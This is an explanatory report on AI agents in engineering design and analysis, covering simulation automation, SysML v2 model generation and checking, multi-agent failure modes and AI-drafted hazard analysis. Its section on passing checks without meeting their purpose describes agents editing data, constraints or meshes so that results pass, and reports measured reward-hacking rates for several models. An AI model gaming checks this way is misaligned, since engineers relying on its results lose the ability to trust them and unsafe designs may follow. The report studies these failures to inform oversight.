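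In a third test, the agents worked through 40 designs in about 40 minutes. They took over setting up the simulations, writing job scripts, watching the queue, extracting the results and choosing the next designs. Menon and colleagues write that a comparable study typically takes an expert days, but they didn't measure this.

The researchers first let the agents work without approvals, and the agents wasted computing time on badly conceived runs. In the 1,800-run campaign, a person therefore had to approve each follow-up study before it started. Experts could read the agent's reasons for proposing a study, and they kept control of the decisions that committed large amounts of computing time. However, approving a study of 1,000 simulations does not mean that anyone has checked the simulations.

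### Finished runs and usable designs

*Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100 percent success rate for a team of agents that designed a wing for a small drone. A "chief engineer" agent divided the work among agents for aerodynamics, noise, structures and optimisation. The researchers set the task themselves as a demonstration. A toolchain can run to the end and still produce a poor design, so it matters what the reported rate counts as success.

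The agents ran 12 airflow simulations to choose a wing profile and then calculated the stresses in 432 versions of its internal structure. They decided which dimensions to try, generated the meshes and passed the aerodynamic loads to the structural program. Specialists on a human team would normally have to agree on all of this. "Success" here means only that all 432 calculations finished without a meshing failure, a solver problem or human help, not that anyone confirmed the wing would hold.

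The best design has a predicted stress of 224 megapascals, 18 percent below the 274 of the best of the 432 versions. But the prediction comes from a statistical model fitted to the earlier calculations, with an uncertainty of 51 megapascals either way. The upper end of that range is 275, so there may be no improvement.

Some of the other results should have made a reviewer suspicious. The agents' task was to focus on minimising noise, but at each speed the noise agent calculated exactly the same level for all four wing profiles, whatever the angle of the wing (135.8 decibels at 25 metres per second, for example). Xu and colleagues conclude that speed dominates the noise, but the same pattern would appear if the noise program had never received the right airflow data for each profile. The agents treated noise as irrelevant to the choice and picked the profile on its aerodynamics.

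The agents' list of simulations also contains an apparent inconsistency. It gives a Reynolds number for each case, which describes the balance between inertia and viscosity in a flow:

Re = Uc/ν

U is the speed, c is the wing's length from front to back, and ν is the kinematic viscosity of the air, normally about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. At 25 metres per second, a wing 0.1 metres from front to back has a Reynolds number of about 170,000, but the list gives 291,000. An aerodynamicist would want to know about the discrepancy, though it may be only a labelling error, since the list gives the right speed and wing size.

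Xu and colleagues compared the aerodynamics and noise agents with wind-tunnel measurements of a standard profile. The airflow results were reasonable at small angles but worse near stall, where the wing loses lift. The noise predictions were typically off by 4 to 6 decibels. They judge this accurate enough for preliminary design. Their published comparisons don't cover the structural agent, which produced the 100 percent figure.

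In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' finished calculations are usable. They rewrote 53 problems from published papers, on subjects such as scheduling, planning and control, as tasks for agents. They counted a solution as feasible only if it used the data in the problem and met all the physical, safety and operating constraints. Software checked the numbers, and human experts confirmed the verdicts. An existing data-science agent running on GPT-4o produced numerical answers to 33 of the problems, but only 3 of those answers were feasible. The others typically contradicted the data or broke a constraint.

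Zhou and colleagues built a system with five agents and a coordinator that decides which agent should fix a problem. When a calculation fails, the coordinator can send the work back to the agent that extracted the data or to the one that wrote the equations. An engineer usually makes that decision. With GPT-4o, the system found feasible solutions to 34 problems, compared with 25 when the same agents worked in a fixed order. It solved 40 with DeepSeek-V3 and 27 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models are old by late 2026 standards, so newer ones would probably do better.

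The same tests are a reason to be careful with automatic judges like the one at GKN. Language models that graded the written solutions gave fairly high marks to many infeasible ones because the writing was clear and well organised.

### What companies can buy and what they use

Some simulation software now includes AI assistants. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues looked at the assistants in Ansys and COMSOL software in early 2026 and concluded that they were of limited use for coordinating work across tools. Each assistant can access the model open in its own program, but not the company's procedures, its in-house tools or the data from other stages of the analysis. At GKN, such an assistant could have helped set up the simulation, but it couldn't have looked up the company's procedure or run the load-processing program.

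A newer vendor, Cosmon, offers agents that operate commercial design and simulation programs. The GKN researchers also ruled out this option, because a company can't adapt such a product itself and they wanted engineers to be able to inspect and trace everything the agent does. They recommend that each company set up its own simple agent on a general framework, as they did with Claude Code.

Ansys advertises its assistant as a way to work "faster and smarter", but this slogan is not a test result. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues compared the assistants using the vendors' descriptions, without running the products, so their comparison can't measure how often the assistants make mistakes.

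Of the systems with published measurements, only Volvo's is in regular production use. It is now the company's main way of developing endpoints for the vehicle server. It is also one of the most tightly constrained, with a fixed order of steps, automatic tests and specialists who decide the uncertain cases. The GKN agent has more freedom and works closer to safety-critical analysis, but GKN's researchers have demonstrated it only on a test case. They expect a dispute over whether such agents can do work that counts towards certifying an engine.

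## Can agents keep a shared system model correct and consistent?

At GKN, the agent's load files went into a single analysis, and the engineer running it could inspect them. But an agent that edits the system model changes something every team reads. The structures team gets its interfaces from the model, the software team gets its signals, and the test team gets the requirements it has to verify. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen et al., 2026) describes this model as the single authoritative one from which documents and simulations derive. If an agent gets an interface in it wrong, several teams may build on the mistake before anyone compares their work.

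Sharing a system model between companies is harder still. *Framework for AI-enabled Collaborative Engineering* (2026), a white paper from the industry association prostep ivip, describes an exercise in which suppliers modelled parts of a Mars rover and a lead company combined them, with help from an AI assistant. The suppliers used their own libraries and naming rules, so they delivered elements that meant the same thing but didn't fit together. One partner might write "sensor" where another writes the German "Fühler". Differences in the level of detail caused even more trouble.

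### Three tests on one wheel

An agent-generated system model can pass or fail three separate tests. Its syntax is valid if a modelling tool can read the text and resolve every name in it. Its views agree if the diagrams and tables showing different aspects of the system describe the same parts, connections and values. The model is accurate if it describes the system people intend to build.

The fragment below, in the text form of SysML v2, extends an example by LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026). It adds invented dimensions and a sensor that calculates a car's speed from the rotation of its wheel.

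```
package WheelExample {
    private import ISQ::*;
    private import SI::*;

    part def Wheel {
        attribute hubDiameter : LengthValue = 0.406 [m];
        part tire {
            attribute width : LengthValue = 0.205 [m];
            attribute height : LengthValue = 0.113 [m];
        }
        attribute outerDiameter : LengthValue
            = hubDiameter + 2 * tire.height;
    }

    part def SpeedSensor {
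        attribute wheelDiameter : LengthValue = 0.632 [m];
    }
}
```

The tyre's height is the thickness of rubber between the hub and the road, so the outer diameter is 0.406 + 2 × 0.113 = 0.632 metres. The sensor uses the same figure.

Deleting a semicolon breaks the grammar of SysML v2, so any parser will reject the text. Deleting the line that defines the height leaves the grammar correct, but the formula for the outer diameter then refers to a property that no longer exists. A parser that checks only grammar accepts this version. SysIDE, a production checker that examines the whole system model, rejects it because "height" is undefined.

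Suppose a designer chooses a larger hub of 0.432 metres. The outer diameter becomes 0.658 metres, but the sensor still uses 0.632 metres and shows a speed about 4 percent too low. Both figures are valid lengths, so the checker reports no error. The wheel team may not notice either if its diagram leaves out the sensor. An engineer could prevent this by making the sensor refer to the wheel's diameter instead of storing a copy.

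Finally, suppose the original formula uses the tyre's width instead of its height, and somebody updates the sensor to match the result, 0.816 metres. Every name exists, the units are right and the two parts agree. But the wheel's diameter depends on the tyre's height, so the sensor now shows a speed 29 percent too high. A language model could easily introduce this error while fixing the missing height, because replacing an unknown name with a known one removes the error message.

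### Getting a system model accepted

In August 2025, language models were still poor at writing system models. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SysMBench, a set of 151 short system descriptions, each paired with a reference model in SysML. Seventeen language models wrote a system model from each description. GPT-4.1 then split the generated and reference models into small claims, such as the existence of a particular attribute or connection, and judged which ones matched.

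Precision, P, is the share of claims in the generated model that the reference supports. Recall, R, is the share of claims in the reference that the generated model covers. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Qwen3-32B had the best score, 62 percent, with 66 percent precision and 58 percent recall. GPT-4.1 was more precise, at 71 percent, but left out more than half of what the references contained. Putting the formal grammar of SysML into the prompt made the output look more like the reference text but no more accurate. Claude 3 Opus's precision, for example, fell from 70 to 57 percent. Jin and colleagues attribute such losses to optional constructs that the language models added to satisfy the grammar.

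It is hard to say how good a system model with a score of 62 percent would be in practice. Each description has only one reference, so a sensible alternative design can lose points. But the references come mostly from teaching material and average 41 lines, far shorter than a system model for a car or an aircraft. All 17 language models are also out of date.

In a study published in July 2026, LaVoie and colleagues gave the same 151 descriptions to four newer language models. They checked each result with SysIDE and returned any error messages to the language model for correction until SysIDE found no errors. SysIDE accepted 309 of the 604 first drafts, or 51.16 percent. It accepted 83 percent of first drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 39 to 42 percent from GPT-5.2 Codex, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral Large. Overall, 84 percent had passed after one repair and 94 percent after two.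 All 604 passed within seven repairs.

Sixty of the first drafts passed a grammar parser but failed the SysIDE checker, which usually indicates a problem like the one in the wheel example, where a name refers to nothing. When an error remained after a repair attempt, the language model had most often left the faulty lines unchanged.

This is a real improvement, because engineers can't display or analyse a system model that their tools won't load. An MCP server for SysML v2 can prevent malformed requests in a similar way. But people may trust a file's contents more once it loads, as with the thruster files for Mars Climate Orbiter. LaVoie and colleagues didn't test whether the accepted models described the intended systems, behaved correctly or covered all the requirements. They had SysMBench's reference models but didn't score the final versions against them, so nobody knows how the repairs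 affected the models' accuracy. Nearly all the accepted models describe structure, such as parts, ports and connections, and very few contain requirements.

Companies also rarely have a tidy paragraph from which to build a system model. *NEXUS* (2026) describes three agents that build SysML v2 models from long technical PDFs. One agent extracts the system's parts, connections and behaviour from the document. Another writes the model in three phases and corrects it using a compiler's error messages, and the third checks the model's structure and meaning. People oversee each stage. On eight industrial documents, every result had valid syntax, compared with 38 percent for a method that generated the model in one attempt. The agents still invented content, but less than that method by a factor of 2.4. Eight documents are too few to show how well the agents would handle a company's whole archive.

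### Interfaces that exist in only one diagram

A language model can write a diagram with valid syntax and still invent an interface that appears in none of the other diagrams. Velsh, Petrovic and Knoll (2026) measured this in *Stateful Multi-Agent LLMs for Cross-View Interface Alignment in Automotive Model-Based Systems Engineering*, using a system that warns people when somebody has left a child in a parked car. The system must, for example, sound the horn and flash the hazard lights if the cabin gets too hot while the car is locked.

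The language model had to produce three diagrams in UML, the general software modelling language on which the first version of SysML was based. A class diagram lists the components and their functions, an activity diagram shows the decisions, and a sequence diagram shows which components exchange messages and when. Every participant in the sequence diagram should also exist in the class diagram. Velsh and colleagues measure this as traceability:

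T = |L ∩ C| / |L| × 100

L is the set of participants in the sequence diagram, and C is the set of components in the class diagram. T is the percentage of participants in L that also appear in C, so if the sequence diagram has ten participants and only four are in the class diagram, T is 40 percent. Another measure was how many of the required vehicle signals appeared, under exactly the right names, in the activity diagram's decisions.

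They started with the language model alone and added one aid at a time:

| Set-up | Traceability | Required signals used |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 18% | 12% |
| With a searchable catalogue of standard vehicle signals | 34% | 59% |
| With a syntax check as well | 41% | 64% |
| With a second language model checking the diagrams as well | 97% | 87% |

The catalogue helped the language model find the right signals, but the model often used them in the sequence diagram without declaring the matching function in the class diagram. With the syntax check, every diagram compiled, yet more than half the participants in the sequence diagram still had no counterpart in the class diagram.

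The largest gain came from the second language model, which compared each diagram with the catalogue and the earlier diagrams, then sent back a list of faults. If the sequence diagram needed a function missing from the class diagram, the system could go back and add it there. Each type of diagram took three to six rounds on average.

In Velsh and colleagues' own figures, about one in eight required signals was still missing from the activity diagram or had the wrong name, which contradicts their description of the result as "zero-error" architecture. In a child-warning system, that could be the signal for an occupied seat. The paper's abstract gives a traceability of 0 percent for the set-up with the catalogue, while its results table gives 34 percent. The experiment covers only one scenario, so the size of the gain may be quite different in others.

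If a language model invents a function in the sequence diagram, the system may return to the class diagram and add it there. The two diagrams then agree, but the function may still be unnecessary or wrong. Checking the catalogue can confirm only that a signal exists in the standard, not that this car needs it. The checker is also a language model and may reject a valid interface, so the system stops after 40 rounds and hands the problem to a person.

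In October 2026, Aryashad and Jin tested agreement on a broader set of systems in *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models*. They ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 100 sets of five linked SysML diagrams, all checked by human reviewers. In one test, they damaged a single diagram and asked for an exact repair. The strongest version, Sol, repaired 99.8 percent of the syntax errors but only 64.3 percent of the errors that changed the diagram's meaning but left it readable.

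Sol corrected visible errors much more reliably than omissions. It repaired 92 percent of the cases in which a relation pointed the wrong way, but only 9 percent of those in which a requirement was missing. One missing requirement concerned the supply voltage of an anti-lock brake controller. The system description gave the range, 10 to 16 volts, and another diagram had a matching property, but Sol reversed a correct link between two other requirements instead of restoring the missing one. The result displayed properly but contained one more error than before.

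The test was easier than real maintenance in one respect, because the language model was told in the prompt which diagram was damaged and that it contained exactly one error. The scoring may have been too strict, however, because a repair had to match the original exactly. A model that restored the right requirement under a different name would probably have failed.

In the other test, Aryashad and Jin changed one diagram and asked each language model to update the rest. They graded the updates with an F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and unnecessary changes. Sol scored 100 percent for renaming an element and 99.3 percent for removing one, but only 42.7 percent for adding one. When they added a set of auxiliary valves to the brake system's structure, the expected update also added the valves to the requirement and sequence diagrams. All three language models left those diagrams unchanged,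 and in two cases the stated reason was that the valves weren't mentioned there.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain the low score. The language models were instructed to update a diagram only if it "genuinely references the edited element", and a diagram can hardly refer to an element just added elsewhere. The score is therefore weak evidence that these models can't handle additions. But it shows how an ordinary instruction can leave a system model incomplete, and a company could easily write a similar one to prevent unnecessary edits by an agent.

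An agent also needs to remember what the system model already contains. In a trial with six engineers, prostep ivip's assistant lost track of existing elements, which led to duplicate packages and missing links. The prostep ivip paper concludes that fully autonomous modelling isn't yet feasible for complex tasks. Its benchmark used language models from mid-2025, so that conclusion may be out of date for simpler changes, such as renaming.

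### Valid models of the wrong system

Software can check for false statements that break general rules of engineering. For example, a SysML v2 compiler may accept a connection between a fuel port and an electrical port, even though it could not work. Al-Shami and colleagues listed which types of port can be connected and which units belong to which quantities. They then inserted faults into valid vehicle models, kept the faulty versions that still compiled, and trained small language models to repair them. Training raised the share of such faults repaired from under 3 percent to over 91 percent. The language models propose an edit for an engineer to review, which is easier to check than a rewritten file.

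The method works for rules that somebody has written down. About 93 percent of the inserted faults were incompatible connections, and the researchers generated them from the same rules they gave the language models as guidance. Such rules wouldn't catch a tyre's width being used in place of its height, because both are lengths in metres.

Requirements are harder still, because no law of physics determines what a customer wants. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025, in *Systems Engineering*) compared documents written by language models with an expert team's documents for an unmanned military ground vehicle, a teaching case from the US Defense Acquisition University. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Newer models had replaced all three by the time it appeared.

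An automatic measure of similarity gave the language models almost zero at first. Once the prompts also fixed the length of each answer, Claude scored 0.99 out of a possible 1. The researchers then read Claude's answers closely and found three types of failure:

- **Premature requirements.** Claude turned broad needs into detailed requirements before anyone had done the analysis to support them. Asked for an environmental attribute, the experts had written that the vehicle must comply with environmental law. Claude wrote that it "shall" work from −20 to +60 °C, with no source for either limit.
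- **Unsubstantiated estimates.** Claude gave a unit cost of $383 million, while the experts' figure was $0.60 million. It then put the total cost of owning the vehicles at $25 million, less than a tenth of its price for one.
- **Overspecification.** Claude added demands that nobody had asked for or could verify. Where the experts wanted a probability above 0.95 of detecting a mine, Claude wanted the vehicle to protect soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from threats including natural disasters and disease.

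Some of the prompts made these mistakes more likely. "Environmental" could reasonably mean the weather, and the prompt contained no data for calculating a cost. An expert would have asked a question or declined to give a figure. The study also covered only one case and used prose documents, and its close reading was limited to Claude, so it isn't evidence of how often current agents make such mistakes in a SysML model. Topcu and colleagues expected newer models to do significantly better, but thought a lack of specialist context might remain a problem.

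All three types of failure could pass a syntax check if an agent wrote them into a system model. A simple comparison would expose the contradictory costs. The temperature range would be harder to catch, because an agent could copy the same range into every view and each team would then design for it. An engineer would have to ask where the range came from to find out that it had no basis.

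## How do agents fail, and which errors go unnoticed?

Some agent errors, such as producing a file the solver can't read, stop the toolchain. These cause delays but rarely reach the finished design. A silent error lets the toolchain finish and produce a plausible result, such as when an agent copies an unsupported temperature range into every view of a system model.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use the term for two of the four changes in the GKN load delivery, the imperial units and the factor of 1.04 on forces in the x direction. Their agent handled both correctly in every run they reported, so the effect of missing one has to be calculated.

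### The cost of a missing 4 percent

If an agent leaves out the factor of 1.04, the true stress is 4 percent higher than the computed stress wherever the x forces dominate and stress rises in proportion to load. For example, if the computed stress is 400 megapascals and the limit is 500, the true stress is 416 and the part passes the strength check either way.

Fatigue is less forgiving. Metal that can easily carry a load once may crack after carrying it many thousands of times. Engineers often estimate the number of load cycles to failure, N, with a power law:

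N = C / Sᵐ

S is the size of the repeated stress, C is a constant for the material, and m is the fatigue exponent, which depends on the material and the shape of the part. The constant cancels when the true life is compared with the predicted one:

N_true / N_predicted = 1 / 1.04ᵐ

With an exponent of 5, the ratio is 0.82, so the part's life is about 18 percent shorter than predicted. A part predicted to last 20,000 flights would last about 16,400. With an exponent of 10, its life would be about 32 percent shorter, or about 13,500 flights. Engineers normally leave a margin for uncertain loads and materials, which might well absorb an error of this size, but nobody would know that part of the margin had been used up.

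A units error is much bigger. If the agent reads pounds-force as newtons, the true stress is about 4.45 times the computed value, and with an exponent of 5 the true life is less than a thousandth of the prediction. A reviewer is more likely to notice this. The GKN agent's output included a comparison with the previous analysis, where a drop in loads of more than three quarters would look odd after a modest redesign of a nearby part. A 4 percent difference would look like an effect of the redesign.

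A large error can still go unnoticed, as the same factor of 4.45 did for months on Mars Climate Orbiter. To catch one, a reviewer needs some independent idea of what the answer should be.

### Fifty steps in a row

A long job gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the job takes 50 steps, each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent of each other. The probability that every step is right is:

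0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

About four jobs in ten therefore contain at least one error. Now add a check after each step that catches 80 percent of the errors, and assume that the agent correctly repairs everything the check catches. The chance of an error surviving at any one step falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent:

(1 − 0.01 × 0.2)⁵⁰ = 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

Even with checks, one job in ten goes wrong, and in each of those jobs the checks have missed at least one error. To get 99 jobs in 100 right without checks, the agent could make no more than about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

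This arithmetic relies on independence, which is often a poor assumption for agents. If a second check caught the same share of the remaining errors as the first caught of the original ones, it would leave 4 percent of the original errors and raise the success rate from 90 to 98 percent. But if both checks use the same language model, and the model misreads an ambiguous load file the same way each time, the second check may find nothing new, leaving the success rate at 90 percent.

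Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of shared weakness "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Their paper offers guidance for organisations and doesn't measure how often either problem occurs.

Dependence between errors can also make the figure of 61 percent too pessimistic. One misread unit, for example, may spoil ten later steps. If errors cluster like this, an average of one error per hundred steps leaves more jobs free of errors. In the extreme case, where each job is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 99 jobs in 100 would be right. The wrong one would be hard to spot because all its results would agree with each other.

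### Mistakes between agents

Dividing a job among several agents adds handovers, where mistakes can start even if each agent does its own part well. Suppose one agent correctly reports that the turbine structure has a "positive margin", meaning a margin of strength. No program fails, but a second agent, which writes the summary, assumes the margin also covers fatigue, so nobody runs the fatigue calculation.

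In 2025, Cemri and colleagues classified the failures of teams of AI agents into 14 types, based on records of 1,642 runs in seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises the three groups these types fall into: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. It connects these groups with the instructions each agent receives, the handovers, and the criteria for deciding when the job is finished.

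*ToMAS* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor specification and coordination, and fewer to weaknesses in the underlying language models. It adds that agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine their information. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models would be "insufficient" to remove all 14 types of failure. That was a prediction about future models based on runs that are now old, and current agents probably fail less often. But improving a model cannot give an agent information about a decision that another agent left out of its message.

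Adding agents to review the work doesn't always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which teams of agents estimated a probability. In a team that worked in a fixed sequence, the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team gave a confident answer anyway. In a team whose members criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The second still matters to engineers who see only a team's final answer, because they would miss a disagreement that was a good reason to look more closely.

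*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving disagreements and having people review high-risk work. But it examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether communication faults are also common in runs that end in a correct answer.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of agents carrying out investigations. The clearest difference was faulty verification, where an agent approves a wrong output. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, it happened in 94 percent of failed runs and 50 percent of successful ones.

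Part of this difference is almost inevitable, since an agent that reaches a wrong answer has usually approved something wrong along the way. More surprisingly, half of the GPT-OSS-120B runs that reached the right answer also included a faulty approval, so a correct final result is weak evidence that an agent's checks work.

### When a tool reports that all is well

Agents also rely on what their tools report. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how language models respond when a software security tool is wrong. They gave the models short C or C++ functions, along with notes on each from a program that analyses code without running it. They then asked whether each function contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

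The researchers falsified some of the notes to report either a missing safety check as present (a false all-clear) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). They compared the models' verdicts on the same functions when given false notes and when given true notes about the same operations.

False all-clears made several models worse at recognising vulnerable functions. Deepseek-chat recognised 75 percent of them with true notes but only 64 percent with false all-clears. When Liu and Gao repeated the experiment on seven more models, four did significantly worse, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested. They even helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79 percent of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67 percent after true notes.

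The models' written answers suggest a reason. After an alarm, a model typically went to the line in question and found the supposedly missing check. After an all-clear, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other parts of the code. Liu and Gao compare this with automation bias in people.

The models could have caught more of the false all-clears. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to compare each note with the code, it refuted 76 percent of them, nearly the same share as for false alarms. Getting it to do so during an ordinary audit was harder. Relabelling each all-clear as a claim "to verify" raised accuracy from 64 to 82 percent at first, but only from 38 to 45 percent on new functions, a gain that could be due to chance.

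Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. When the model received a list of the notes that the code contradicted, its accuracy with false all-clears rose from 54 to 66 percent in a test that Liu and Gao had planned in advance. A second model, qwen-plus, gained half as much, and its gain could be due to chance.

All the models came from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families and saw each function in isolation, so agents with other models and more context may behave differently. The experiment also didn't cover a problem with engineering tools, which often give all-clears that are true but limited in scope. When a finite element solver reports that a calculation has converged, it has found a stable solution to the equations it received, but the loads may still have been in the wrong units. An agent that treats "converged" as "correct" makes much the same mistake as the models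 in the experiment, even though the solver has worked as intended.

### Passing a check without meeting its purpose

Most engineering checks stand in for something that is harder to measure. People want a bracket that won't break, so they require the highest computed stress to stay below a limit. Suppose an optimisation program has to make the bracket as light as possible and can choose the mesh for the stress calculation. A coarse mesh tends to smooth out a sharp peak in the stress. The program can therefore follow its instructions exactly and meet the limit by making the mesh coarser around the peak, without adding metal. The bracket may then break even though it passed the check.

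Agents have more opportunities to do this than an ordinary optimiser, because they can often edit the input data and scripts as well as the design. Zhou and colleagues write that code-generating agents often get a program to run by changing the data or the constraints.

Suppose an agent has to schedule electricity for a neighbourhood whose battery holds 100 kilowatt-hours, but the evening demand requires 120. If the agent enters 120 as the battery's capacity, the solver will return a schedule that is valid for the model but needs more electricity than the real battery can hold. In a system built by Zhou and colleagues, one agent compares the mathematical model with the original problem. When they removed that agent, the share of usable solutions fell sharply.

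An agent may change the data through a misunderstanding, but training can also make such shortcuts more likely. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for outputs that pass a test. NIST, the US standards institute, describes reward hacking as models settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A model may continue to do this after training.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates of this kind of cheating for current models across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 percent. The scenarios did not test engineering design, so the rates can't predict how often an agent would cheat on a stress analysis. But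 they differ so widely that it is worth asking which model a product uses.

Even the lowest rate of cheating matters if an agent has many opportunities to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents get such opportunities many times a day and that the target rate should be "very close to 0%". An agent that cheats at a rate of 0.8 percent per opportunity has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

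### Sleipner A

People have also approved analyses with silent errors, some of them very large. On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors, a builder of offshore platforms, was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked and water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it. According to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), all 22 people on board escaped, and the structure capsized and sank in 18 minutes. The total loss was about $700 million, according to *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000).

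The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Small triangular spaces between them, called tricells, were open at the top, so they filled with seawater that pressed on their walls. The designers had calculated the forces with a finite element model, which underestimated the shear force at the ends of the tricell walls. Shear force tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. Wackers puts the underestimate at about 43 percent, while an extract from a report by the research institute SINTEF gives 47 percent. The true force was therefore between 1.75 and 1.9 times the calculated one.

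Collins and colleagues found that a second error contributed to the failure. The design formulas, taken from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, greatly overestimated the wall's resistance to shear. They predicted that the wall would hold up to the water pressure at a depth of 120 metres. It had to withstand the pressure at 70 metres safely, and it failed at about 65. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also attributes the failure to two simultaneous errors, but identifies the second as the arrangement of the steel reinforcement. The two explanations are compatible, because the designers left extra steel out of that part of the wall after the calculations had shown no need for it.

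The design passed several reviews. Software checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load cases and picked out the critical ones, which engineers could check by hand. The software underestimated the force on the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it left them off the list. An agent that selects which results an engineer sees could cause the same problem.

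Some reviewers nearly found the fault. Veritec, an outside company that verified parts of the design, raised concerns about irregular elements in the finite element model. The design team then had two consultants check all the distorted elements, and they proposed corrections in several places, including the domes on top of the cells. But the team decided that the distortion in the tricells didn't matter, because according to its handbook, results were generally good for distortions of up to 45 degrees, and these were only 13 and 26 degrees. The team had also reduced the number of elements across each tricell wall from six to four after a change to the corners, and had considered that harmless too. Wackers writes that, in hindsight, the reduction contributed significantly to the underestimate.

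Wackers nevertheless argues that nobody made an "error" at the time, because the engineers used accepted methods and broke no rule. Collins and colleagues are stricter. They argue that engineers should always do hand calculations, because fairly simple ones can give most of the important figures for even a complex structure. Neither account is fully independent, since the firm responsible for the structural design had hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure, and Wackers relied partly on interviews with engineers who had worked on the platform. In both accounts, the design went through formal quality assurance and nobody stopped it. An agent working from the same handbook would probably have accepted the distorted elements too.

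Correcting the software would take a long time, and each day without the gas field cost perhaps $1 million in lost production. The engineers therefore designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods they had used for the first such platforms 20 years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had finished the design by hand and most of the structure was standing.

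## What happens to hazard analysis when an AI writes the first draft?

On Sleipner A, engineers hand-checked the places that software had identified as critical, but the wall that failed wasn't among them. People also use a hazard analysis to decide where to look. If a language model writes the first version, reviewers may correct every entry and still not notice that a hazard is missing. Some teams may already be taking this risk. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) reports hearing of people who use ChatGPT to analyse safety-critical systems.

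### Why missing hazards matter most

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a widely used hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers and the commands each one gives. For each command, they ask whether a hazard could result if the controller doesn't give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Each case that could lead to a hazard is called an unsafe control action. Finally, the engineers work out what could cause each unsafe control action and write requirements to prevent it.

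Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that could lead to them. With lists this long, a team might well want a program to write the first few hundred entries.

In an invented example, an AI drafts the hazard analysis for a car's automatic emergency brake. It lists a faulty radio as a cause of late braking, although the radio has no connection to the brakes. It also omits the risk that the car will roll backwards after stopping on a hill if the controller releases the brake at once. A reviewer who knows the car will probably delete the radio, and if not, somebody wastes a few hours on it. But unless the reviewer happens to think of the hill, which isn't in the draft, nobody writes a requirement to hold the brake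 or tests the car on a slope.

No later step reliably catches a gap in the hazard analysis. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can confirm a product's hazard analysis is complete before the product is in use. New kinds of failure often come to light only through accidents, years after the design is fixed, and companies seldom share their accident records.

Research on over-reliance has mostly looked at errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, rather than errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid didn't flag it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often describe over-reliance in terms of errors of commission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of error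 as automation bias.

### How good the drafts are

The earliest measurements come from ChatGPT when it still ran on GPT-3. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described three increasingly complex versions of a water heater to ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions. One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90 °C. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but added that the inflow valve doesn't affect the water's temperature, which is wrong because incoming cold water cools the tank.

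Of the 78 answers, 64 percent contained something correct and useful, and 59 percent contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 percent for the simplest heater to 36 percent for the most complex, and even that heater was far simpler than most real products. But Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's reasons, even the wrong ones, often led them to insights that weren't in the answer.

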